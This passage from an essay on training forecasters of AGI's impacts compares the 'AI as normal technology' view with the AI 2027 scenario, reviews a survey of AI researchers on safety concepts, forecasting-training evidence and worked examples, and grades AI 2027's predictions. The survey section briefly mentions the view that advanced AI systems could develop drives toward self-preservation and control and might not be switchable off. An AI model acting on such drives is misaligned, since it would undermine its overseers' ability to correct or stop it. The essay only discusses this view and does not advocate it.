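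Electricity is their main precedent. Its benefits barely appeared in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring, training and organising workers, so nobody could have predicted the delay from the quality of the motors.

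Caution slows adoption too. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do because they suspect sepsis. In hospitals, the tool missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that helps make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods.

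Forecasters need to know how much people use AI as well as how many people use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. A forecaster who knew only the first number would expect much larger economic effects than one who knew both.

The case for AI theory comes from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the team replies that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that past patterns no longer apply. Slow diffusion needn't prevent this, because the first adopters would be the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and are very good at using AI. The intelligence explosion could happen inside them while hospitals were still debating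 sepsis software. The resulting systems could then help remove other obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

The team also argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. The adopters they care most about are AI companies, governments and the military. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so a candidate who read only their essay would have a serious gap in their knowledge.

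Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer with a survey by the American Medical Association. Most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both surveys may be right, since "clinical decisions" covers more than second opinions on diagnoses, and neither figure measures how often a chatbot changed a patient's treatment. Their original essay also has a counterexample to the claim about aggressive adopters. Uber and Cruise took more risks with self-driving cars than Waymo and fell behind it, partly because of their safety failures.

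The main disagreement is about which delays better AI could remove. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because testing on real roads has to be slow and careful. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so much of the delay must come from current AI learning inefficiently from data, and future AI may learn faster. That is a good reply about driving skill, but a weaker one about liability law or a drug trial that has to last five years because researchers want to know how patients are doing after five years.

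Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of the important limits are of this second kind, outside the AI system, so self-improvement wouldn't overcome them. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI does achieve self-improvement. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. To judge whether they are still right about this, a candidate needs up-to-date knowledge of AI research, not just knowledge of past technologies.

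Forecasts made before either essay provide a little evidence. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say that most of its predictions about social effects were wrong even about the direction, and Kokotajlo conceded this. So knowing a lot about AI didn't help him much in predicting its social effects, although this is one person's record.

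A historian would not necessarily have done better. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI's social effects three to five years ahead are anyone's guess. AI companions and the mental health problems linked to chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people predicted hasn't happened. Narayanan and Kapoor also give few forecasts that anyone could score. They attach no probabilities to their predictions, and when the AI 2027 team asked what 2027 would look like, they said it would be pretty much like 2025.

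oliviahelens, who criticises their view in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but argues that gradual effects don't show that AI belongs in the same category as past technologies. We would expect a slow start whether AI resembles electricity or is something new that has only begun to spread.

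A trainer can choose which subjects to teach first based on the questions candidates want to answer. History and economics come first for candidates predicting how many firms will use AI in two years. Those asking whether AI companies could automate their own research need to start with machine learning and theory, since a precedent like the electrification of factories helps very little there. Questions about AGI itself require both groups of subjects, because candidates have to judge when the precedents stop applying.

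### What a survey of AI experts can show

If theory about AI matters, we might expect AI experts to know it already. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, possibly with other advanced capabilities.

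Many respondents didn't know basic ideas in AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, and 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) and 33% for the alignment problem. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better.

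Opinions tended to group into two clusters. The first included the views that future AI systems will be controllable tools without goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The second included the views that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Many people held opinions from both clusters. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least roughly a fifth must have agreed with both.

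People who knew the safety concepts were only slightly less likely to hold the "tool" opinions. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means familiarity statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The correlation between familiarity and thinking that researchers should be concerned was 0.09, too small to distinguish from chance in this sample.

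Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but worried people may also read more about safety, which would produce the same correlation between knowledge and worry. Safety researchers alone could account for part of it, since they know the terms from their work and probably chose that work because they were worried.

Field also ran an experiment that could have separated these explanations. Each respondent read one randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article on AI that didn't mention AGI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the readings had no clear effect. Only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only large effects. A passage that takes under five minutes to read is also a poor substitute for a course.

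Even if learning the concepts makes people more worried, that wouldn't show that the worry is justified. People who know a lot of theology are probably more religious than average, and atheists don't regard this as evidence for God. A trainer should teach instrumental convergence because candidates can't assess an argument they haven't heard. The trainer should then test whether they can explain the argument and the best objection to it, whether or not they accept it.

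### Mapping a question about entry-level jobs

When a candidate has to answer the question "How will AGI change entry-level employment?", it helps to follow the causal chain from what AI can do to how governments respond, and to ask which discipline explains each link.

| Link | What the candidate must estimate | Discipline | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which beginners' tasks AI can do reliably, and at what cost | Machine learning, especially testing | Treating a high exam score as ability to do the job |
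| Product | Whether firms can buy something that does those tasks in their own systems | Software design, and knowledge of the occupation | Overlooking unwritten knowledge that the work depends on |
| Adoption | How many firms use it, and how intensively | Economics and history of technology | Counting everyone who has tried it as a full user |
| Labour demand | Whether firms then hire fewer beginners | Labour economics | Assuming that saving 40% of the work removes 40% of the jobs |
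| Policy | How laws, licensing and subsidies respond | Law and political science | Assuming that voters and professional bodies will do nothing |

The gap between the first two links is easy to miss. Narayanan gives an example from programming in his slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*. The language model is the method, and the AI code editor is a product that somebody had to build around it.

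Some made-up numbers show how much the later links matter. Let *a* be the share of entry-level workers whose employers adopt AI, *s* the share of labour it saves them, and *g* the growth in demand for their work because it has become cheaper. If nothing else changes, and the extra work isn't taken from firms that haven't adopted AI, then

$$\text{change in entry-level jobs} = a\,[(1-s)(1+g)-1]$$

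Suppose AI saves 40% of the labour, so six beginners can do the work of ten. A candidate who knows only about capabilities might forecast that 40% of beginners' jobs will disappear. If the firms that adopt AI employ only 20% of beginners, the loss is 8% of all beginners' jobs. If demand for those firms' work also grows by 50%, they need nine beginners for every ten they had, and the overall loss falls to 2%.

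AGI changes this calculation a lot. If an AI system saves 95% of the labour, demand has to grow twentyfold to keep the same number of people employed. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people will move to new tasks, above all specifying what AI systems should do and checking that they do it. But AGI, by definition, could do many of those tasks too. A candidate who knew only economic history might miss this, while one who knew only AI theory might predict that the jobs will disappear in the year AGI arrives, before most firms have bought it.

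Beginners have a further problem, because checking an AI system's work takes experience. Mint's *Why fears over an AI apocalypse could do India good*, an opinion column, raises the concern that companies will automate the routine work through which young employees develop judgement. If they do, a fall in hiring now would cause a shortage of experienced supervisors later, and governments might start paying firms to take on trainees. The column has no data on this, and a candidate who assumes the five links run in only one direction won't think to look for any.

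### One broad person or a mixed team

Few people know all five links well. An employer can hire one person with broad knowledge or assemble a team of specialists.

Someone with broad knowledge is better placed to notice when parts of a forecast are inconsistent. In a team, the economist may assume that AI remains an assistant while the machine learning specialist assumes that it replaces the worker. Both assumptions may be reasonable, but if the team simply combines the two sets of numbers, its forecast will rest on assumptions that can't both be true. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn that looking for a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* could produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge".

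Specialists know more about each link and can catch errors that a generalist would miss. A team also depends less on one person's reading, but only if its members have read different things. The policy worker who disagreed with Nanda argued for breadth on the grounds that people in a close intellectual community read the same things and think alike, so new insights have to come from outside. A team drawn from a single AI safety group could all make the same mistake, even if its members had different degrees.

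For a single hire, Nanda's standard is a sensible compromise. The person should know each link well enough to notice their own confusion and have a specialist to call about each one. An employer who can afford a team should first have its members agree on what AGI can do in the scenario they are forecasting. Each member should then estimate the whole chain alone, including links outside their field, before the team compares answers. If the economist and the machine learning specialist differ mainly about adoption, they know what to discuss next, and the economist's estimate probably deserves more weight.

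## Training probability judgement

Candidates who have learned some economics and machine learning still have to turn what they know into probabilities. The best-tested training for this is a module, taking less than an hour, that Tetlock's Good Judgment Project wrote for its volunteers in the intelligence agencies' tournament. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the module's results over the tournament's four years, from 2011 to 2015.

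### What the module teaches

The initials of the module's ten principles spell its name, CHAMPS KNOW. The first six principles concern probability and the last four concern politics. The right-hand column applies each principle to the earlier question about what share of firms will say they use AI.

| Letter | Principle | Applied to firms' use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes: start from similar past cases | How fast did firms take up earlier business software? |
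| H | Hunt for the right information | What exactly does the survey ask, and whom? |
| A | Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate | Revise after each new survey |
| M | Mathematical and statistical models | Fit a trend line |
| P | Post-mortem analysis | Afterwards, find out which assumption failed |
| S | Select the right questions to answer | Skip the question if others know far more about it |
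| K | Know the power players and their preferences | What do software vendors and their big customers want? |
| N | Norms and protocols of institutions | How do banks and hospitals approve new software? |
| O | Other perspectives should inform forecasts | Ask a shop owner as well as an engineer |
| W | Wildcards, accidents and black swans | A security failure makes firms switch AI off |

Chang and colleagues illustrate the first principle with the American intelligence estimates of 2002, which stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. At the time, about 4% of the world's countries had or were suspected of having nuclear weapons. Counting chemical and biological weapons too, the figure was about 13% worldwide and 17% in the Middle East. Chang and colleagues found no sign that the analysts had considered any such number. Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s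 is a good reason to go higher than 17%, but an analyst who starts there has to say how much higher and why.

The project kept changing the module. In the first year it tested two courses. One, called CHAMP, taught comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases. The other taught people to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, much as the intelligence agencies already did. The project merged the two courses in the second year, and in the third it added S, all of KNOW and some short quizzes. It therefore tested the module in the table only in its last two years.

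### How much it helped

The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to training or to a control group, and those who returned the next year stayed in the same group. Each year the volunteers chose which of 100 to 150 questions to answer, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The analysis covers only people who answered more than 30 of them. Chang and colleagues use the original Brier score, which adds up the errors on all the possible answers and runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question it is twice the score defined earlier.

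| Year | Training | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability course | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario course | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | Both combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | CHAMPS KNOW | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | CHAMPS KNOW | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

(The abstract gives the range as 6 to 11%, overlooking the second year's 12%.)

On yes-or-no questions, improving a score from 0.42 to 0.38 is like always giving 56% instead of 54% to whatever turns out to happen. Forecasters' scores are close together, so this small gain was 0.3 to 0.6 of the standard deviation between people, which is a lot for an hour's work. It would lift an average untrained forecaster to somewhere around the 61st to 73rd percentile.

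The two years with the KNOW principles had the smallest gains, but this doesn't prove that KNOW was useless, because the questions and many of the people were different. But in the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and the political principles in KNOW had no overall relation to accuracy. Comparison classes had the clearest link to good scores. Post-mortems were linked to bad scores, probably because people write them after a forecast has gone wrong. These are only correlations, because forecasters chose which boxes to tick, and the better forecasters may simply have ticked "comparison classes" more often.

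A newer analysis of the same tournament is less encouraging. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 214 people who had the training with 199 who didn't, including only people who were new in years 2 to 4. The two groups were almost equally accurate (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations). Yet the training had changed how people reasoned. When a language model was used to score their written explanations, the trained group scored higher on statistical reasoning and on use of facts and accessible data, so a trainer who marked only the explanations would have thought the course had succeeded.

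Chang and colleagues' own figures for newcomers are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Trained newcomers did 10%, 3% and 7% better than untrained ones in those three years, but none of these differences was statistically significant by the usual standard. Among returning forecasters the gains were 13% and 9%, both significant. People may need months of forecasting before the principles help them, or returning forecasters may be an unusual group, since they chose to come back. A trainer can reasonably expect the hour to help people who keep forecasting afterwards, but has little reason to expect much from the hour alone.

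### Practice, ability and teams

Chang and colleagues measured practice by how many forecasts a person made on each question. In the full analysis, people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate in all four years, as were people who scored higher on tests of numeracy, spatial reasoning and resisting tempting wrong answers. Training improved accuracy independently of practice and ability. Together with two measures of motivation, these factors explained 10 to 20% of the differences in accuracy. The researchers expected people with more ability or more practice to benefit more from the training, but after the first year they found no sign of this. They suggest that training worked partly by making people practise more. They say three of the four years support this, but the indirect effect through practice was significant in only two.

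*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied the project's first two years in more detail, using over 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.17 with training and 0.30 with working in a team. The project had randomly assigned some people to online teams of about 15, whose members shared articles and criticised each other's reasoning. We can't tell whether these people would have remained more accurate after leaving their teams, because they could use what their teammates told them when making forecasts.

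Intelligence had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy, and so did political knowledge, as measured by true-or-false tests of current affairs. So knowing about politics seems to help, although a few minutes of advice to think about politics doesn't seem to.

The strongest correlation, 0.49, was with how often people updated their forecasts. This may reflect newer information rather than greater skill, because a person who revises a forecast in the last week knows more than someone who made theirs three months earlier. When Mellers and colleagues analysed only each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, while the effects of training, teams and ability remained. Trainers should still teach people to update because it improves the current forecast, but the correlation isn't evidence that it will improve their first forecast on the next question.

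The project also tracked its forecasters' performance and, after the first year, put the top 2% in five elite teams. To test whether early results predicted later ones, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, when each person had tried about 15. The gap between the groups lasted for the rest of the two years and averaged more than half a standard deviation. Early results can therefore help an employer choose which forecasters to keep, but selection doesn't improve anyone's forecasting.

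None of this evidence covers the questions an expert on AGI's impacts would mostly face. The intelligence agencies picked the questions, and nearly all were about politics and economics. The 199 questions in the first two years stayed open for 109 days on average, and the longest for 418. Mellers and colleagues admit that the task had several of the features that Shanteau associated with poor performance, including delayed feedback. They argue that people could learn anyway because each forecaster got results on about 121 questions, but nobody gets that many results on ten-year questions. The principle with the best evidence, starting from comparison classes, is hardest to apply to AGI because it has no past cases.

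### Newer attempts to teach calibration

A Brier score depends on two skills. Calibration is one, and the other is resolution, the ability to tell the events that will happen from those that won't. If a share *b* of the events happen, then on the simpler scale

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + b(1-b)$$

Someone who always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because their forecasts don't separate the events that happen from those that don't. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a common hypothesis that calibration training improves calibration and knowledge of the subject improves resolution. If that's right, candidates need both a forecasting course and reading on the subject.

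Even calibration is hard to teach. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) found that telling people how they had performed reduced their overconfidence. But in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025), one group received a score after every answer and a summary of their over- or underconfidence after every block, and its calibration did not improve. People who scored high on open-mindedness were better calibrated, but they didn't improve either.

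*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a more successful experiment, in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a type associated with cancer. They first judged 100 images, seeing the right answer after each, then practised with predictions from an AI model that was 94% accurate, and finally judged new images alone. At the start they were right about 70% of the time, yet nearly half their answers were at most 10% or at least 90%. Half the cells were cancerous, so their calibration error and resolution imply a Brier score of about 0.25 to 0.27, no better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

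One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. A second saw corrected probabilities, usually close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the model's verdicts. Only the first group became better calibrated, with its error falling from 0.063 to 0.041. This is probably because near-certainty is justified for a model that is right 94% of the time but not for a novice who is right 70% of the time. Trainees could become overconfident in the same way if they copy a superforecaster's confidence without matching the accuracy behind it.

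But these people were judging pictures, not future events. Much of the gain may also have come from moving every answer towards 50%, which helps only people who are overconfident.

### Could forecasters practise like musicians?

Muehlhauser hoped that people could train probability judgement as hard as musicians train, and an hour-long module is a weak test of that. Ericsson's theory of deliberate practice came largely from studying violinists. In this kind of practice, a teacher sets tasks with clear goals and immediate feedback, and the student works on them alone. Students who had accumulated more hours of it tended to play better. If the same were true of forecasting, even the best forecasters might be far from the limit of what practice could achieve.

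In 2014 Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald combined 157 results covering more than 11,000 people to estimate how much of the difference in performance such practice explains. *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick, 2016) reports that it explained 26% in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014) puts the overall figure at about 12%. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald later corrected the paper in *Corrigendum* (2018), so these percentages are approximate. Forecasting for a living is a profession, so the figure for professions seems to count against Muehlhauser's hope.

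Ericsson (2016) replied that 9 of the 52 results in Macnamara and her colleagues' later study of sports weren't pure measures of practice. He also said they had left out two studies in which hours of individual training with a coach had correlations of 0.87 and 0.92 with performance, which would explain 76% and 85% of the differences. But the first of these studies compared international with national athletes, and apparently included only about 30. Coaches may also give more time to athletes who are already winning. *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016), the reply to Ericsson, argues that he made errors and omissions, and that practice still leaves most of the variation in sports performance unexplained. Researchers who later repeated the original violin study found a substantial effect, but a considerably smaller one than Ericsson's.

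Macnamara and colleagues are more convincing about whether practice explains who becomes the best. Chess masters have practised for between about 3,000 and 23,000 hours, so something else must matter too. But a trainer wants to know how much practice would improve a given person, and the percentages don't measure that. If every pupil has had the same reading lessons, the lessons explain none of the differences between them, though few could read without them. Perhaps practice explains so little in the professions because hardly any professionals practise in Ericsson's sense.

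The tournament weakly suggests that ordinary practice may not improve forecasting. In the fourth year, forecasters spent about four hours a week on it, or roughly 150 hours over nine months. Yet untrained people who came back for a second year scored 0.39 (lower is better), the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year they did worse than the newcomers, 0.36 against 0.33, although that year's newcomers included people from rival teams. This wasn't deliberate practice in Ericsson's sense, since nobody coached these people or chose exercises for their weaknesses, and Chang and colleagues say the tournament couldn't test his theory. A proper test would randomly assign some people to several hundred hours of coached exercises, then compare their scores on new questions with those of people who weren't coached.

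A course in probability judgement would need faster feedback than forecasting tournaments provide. A violinist hears a wrong note at once, while the average tournament forecaster got about five results a month. Students could get hundreds of results in a week by answering questions with known answers, such as the population of a country or the outcome of an obscure past election. This practice might improve their calibration, but it wouldn't teach them anything about how firms adopt AI.

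### One forecaster's routine

Lennart Heim studied the computing power behind advanced AI at RAND, an American research organisation. He is also one of the "Pro Forecasters" on RAND's public forecasting platform, a group chosen for their accurate track records. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* (2024), he describes starting with a calibration workshop that used questions like how many cows there are on the planet. He then joined a forecasting platform, where he met a group every two weeks to work on forecasts together.

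Now he reads the daily news with his open questions in mind. Sometimes he finds a signpost to watch for and writes it down, and sometimes he changes a forecast immediately. When he looks at a trend, he asks whether it is linear or exponential. He likes to forecast demand for computing power, the subject he knows best. He tells beginners to read Tetlock's "Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters" and then start forecasting.

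The routine fits the tournament evidence fairly well, especially the group work and the constant updating. It also takes little extra time, because he would be reading the news anyway. But the account comes from an interview published by his employer, which doesn't give his scores, and plenty of mediocre forecasters may have the same habits. His best-known success, as one of a group that predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, was also a short-range geopolitical forecast.

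### A forecast from start to finish

In October 2026, a trainer might ask what share of American firms will report using AI in July 2027. About 18% of firms reported using it in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026 in response to the same Census Bureau survey question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

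**Extrapolate.** The share rose 4 points in eight months, or half a point a month. Another twelve months at that rate gives

$$22 + 12 \times 0.5 = 28\%$$

Heim's question about the shape of the trend makes little difference in the short term. If the share grows by a constant proportion rather than in a straight line, it reaches about 30%. Over five years the difference is large, because the straight line gives 52% and the exponential gives 99%. Rounding affects even the short-term forecast. The straight line would give about 26% if the true figures were 18.4% and 21.6%, and about 30% if they were 17.6% and 22.4%.

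To adjust the forecast, the trainee writes down what could change the trend. Growth may slow because the firms that found AI easiest to adopt have probably already done so. It may also speed up because AI products are improving and vendors are adding AI to software that firms already own. The trainee thinks the case for slower growth is slightly stronger and lowers the forecast by one point, to 27%. Lowering it by ten points would require very strong reasons, since simple extrapolation often beats individual forecasters.

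The trainee gives an 80% interval of 23% to 32%, meaning a 10% chance of a result below it and a 10% chance of one above. The trainer also asks for the probability that the figure will be 30% or more, and the trainee says 20%. That is consistent with the interval, but 5% wouldn't be, because the trainee has already put 10% on results above 32%.

**Update.** The trend line passes through 25% in January 2027. Suppose the January survey says 27%. The trainee judges that a January figure this high has a 45% chance if July is going to reach 30%, and a 15% chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The prior odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and

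$$0.25 \times 3 = 0.75, \qquad \frac{0.75}{1+0.75} \approx 43\%$$

The same judgements imply that a January figure below 27% should have lowered the trainee's forecast to 14%. Many people would raise their forecast after good news but not lower it after bad news. Another common mistake is to update again after reading a newspaper article about the January survey. This counts the same evidence twice, which makes the ratio 9 and the forecast 69%.

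On the simpler Brier scale, the 43% forecast scores 0.32 if the share reaches 30% and 0.18 if it doesn't. The original 20% forecast would have scored 0.64 or 0.04. The tournament averaged scores over all the days a question was open, so a trainee who held each forecast for half that time would score 0.48 or 0.11.

The trainer can score the original interval by adding its width to ten times the distance by which it misses the result. Lower scores are better. If the survey result is 28%, the interval from 23% to 32% scores 9, while a bolder trainee's interval from 26% to 29% scores 3. If the result is 33%, the cautious trainee scores 19 and the bold one 43. The trainer also compares the best estimate with the trend line. A result of 26%, for example, would be closer to the trainee's original 27% than to the line's 28%.

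After a result of 33%, the trainee rereads the written reasons. Perhaps the remaining firms weren't slow to adopt, or vendors switched AI on for customers who hadn't asked for it.

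## Turning long-range questions into checkable ones

Trainees who forecast how many firms will report using AI next July can check their answer then, but if they forecast hiring in 2035, they will have left the course long before anyone knows the answer. The sceptic's argument from missing feedback applies to such long-range questions. A trainer can weaken it by finding smaller questions that resolve sooner and bear on the large one. Forecasters do this by splitting the large question into steps, writing a detailed scenario and comparing it with events, or searching for the near-term event that would change their minds most.

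### Splitting a question into steps

Suppose the question is whether American firms will hire at most half as many people into entry-level office jobs in 2035 as in 2025. It doesn't mention AI, because no judge could settle how much of a fall AI had caused. A trainee splits it into steps:

1. Within two years, AI systems can do most of a fixed sample of beginners' office tasks more cheaply than a beginner can (0.5).
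2. If so, most large firms use them for that work by 2033 (0.4).
3. If both happen, hiring falls by at least half by 2035 (0.5).

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.10$$

The second and third probabilities apply only if the earlier steps have happened. A trainee who forgets this might put step 2 at 0.25, which is the chance of wide adoption whether or not the systems pass the test, and get 6%.

Even the correct 10% covers only one route to the outcome. AI systems might pass the test in four years instead of two. Firms might stop hiring beginners because they expect AI to improve, or move the work abroad, or there might be a long recession. If the trainee thinks hiring has an 8% chance of halving when the first route fails at any step, the total is

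$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.08 \approx 0.17$$

So ignoring the other routes left out about two fifths of the probability. Long chains make this worse, because ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and anyone who wants a low number can get one by adding plausible steps.

Small errors also multiply. If each of the three probabilities should have been 0.1 higher, the first route has an 18% chance, and if each should be 0.1 lower, it has a 5% chance. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but errors often have a common cause. Someone too impressed by AI, for example, will probably overestimate every probability.

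Ajeya Cotra's well-known estimate of when transformative AI would arrive shows how much one wrong number can matter. It combined estimates of spending, the price of computing power and the rate at which algorithms improve. In a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander says that Cotra was close on spending and prices but assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold improvement and the second a 243-fold one. Cotra had said she was least sure of this part. Critics could still find the wrong number, which they couldn't have done if she had given only a date.

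Only the first step of the hiring forecast resolves within two years. The forecast rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.08, or about 26%, if AI systems pass the test, and falls to 8% if they fail. The trainee gets a score for the first step and a better-informed forecast for 2035. Surveys can give early evidence on the second step. For the third, the trainee can compare hiring at firms that adopted AI early with hiring at similar firms that didn't, although early adopters may differ in other ways.

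*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that a colleague who disagrees can keep the steps and change the probabilities. But it also warns that people who disagree often see the world differently, so one person's steps may not suit another. An economist who thinks hiring depends mostly on interest rates has little use for a step about what AI systems can do.

### Writing a scenario with signposts

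A scenario describes one possible future as a dated sequence of events, so that readers can compare it with what happens. The best-known AGI scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to make it as concrete and quantitative as possible because claims about the future are often vague. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They later added a second, more hopeful ending.

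Every detail added to a scenario lowers the chance that the whole scenario comes true, just as every added step lowers the product in a decomposition. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are useful even when a particular one is unlikely. It therefore makes more sense to ask which parts of a scenario came true, and whether events are moving faster or slower than it described, than to ask whether all of it came true.

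A reader can also mistake the scenario for its authors' forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI when they published, but their medians were somewhat later. Scoring their forecast requires their probabilities as well as the scenario.

Forecasters can also find signposts by working backwards from a prediction. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at about 6% and describes what would have to happen before then for the prediction to be likely. The author gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had also made intermediate predictions, which would have let people check before the deadline whether the main one was on track.

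Each signpost needs careful wording. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's prediction that AI systems wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a flurry of news about AI proving theorems, she decided the prediction had failed, then looked again and found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. A trainer could avoid some of this ambiguity by listing the journals in advance and stating how much of the work an AI system must do. Trainees can also draw on *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), which collects short-term questions on topics including regulation, militarisation and general warning signs.

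### Comparing AI 2027 with events

In February 2026, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that a leading AI company would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

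Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the paces within each category of prediction, then across categories, and got about 65%. They used this figure to shift the scenario's later dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, which moves this takeoff to late 2027 through mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved it to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

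The table includes some results from a second check, in August 2026.

| Kind | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5%, from a starting point of 72% |
| Capability | Growth in the length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | 1.04 times the pace of one version of the forecast, 0.66 times the pace of another |
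| Business | OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Business | The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead | 0 to 2 months |
| Society | AI agents struggle to get widespread use | Correct, according to the authors |
| Society | The public pays much more attention to AI | No rise in the chosen survey |
| Politics | China brings its AI projects together and makes computing power a priority | No sign of it by August 2026 |

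Coding tasks have two grades because the graph published with the model contained an error. The higher grade is based on comparing reality with what the model implied, and the lower one on comparing it with the graph. The higher grade is better evidence about the model, but an examiner would mark a candidate on the graph.

The capability predictions weren't clearly better than the others. The revenue prediction was close, while the SWE-bench prediction was far too high. But the scenario's largest numerical miss was about public attention, and the change it expected in Chinese policy didn't happen on time. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had also done worse on social effects. Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the rise in AI propaganda predicted in the 2021 scenario didn't happen. That scenario did better on one political question,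 predicting American restrictions on chip exports to China, though it expected them in mid-2024 and they came in late 2022.

Comparing *AI 2027* with other forecasts would tell us more than the pace alone. Respondents to a separate 2025 survey also overestimated SWE-bench scores, predicting 88% for the end of the year when the actual score was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the AGI companies by a factor of about two, whereas *AI 2027*'s forecast of OpenAI's revenue was only slightly too low. This suggests some skill at forecasting revenue, but the evidence is a single prediction about one company.

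### Authors marking their own work

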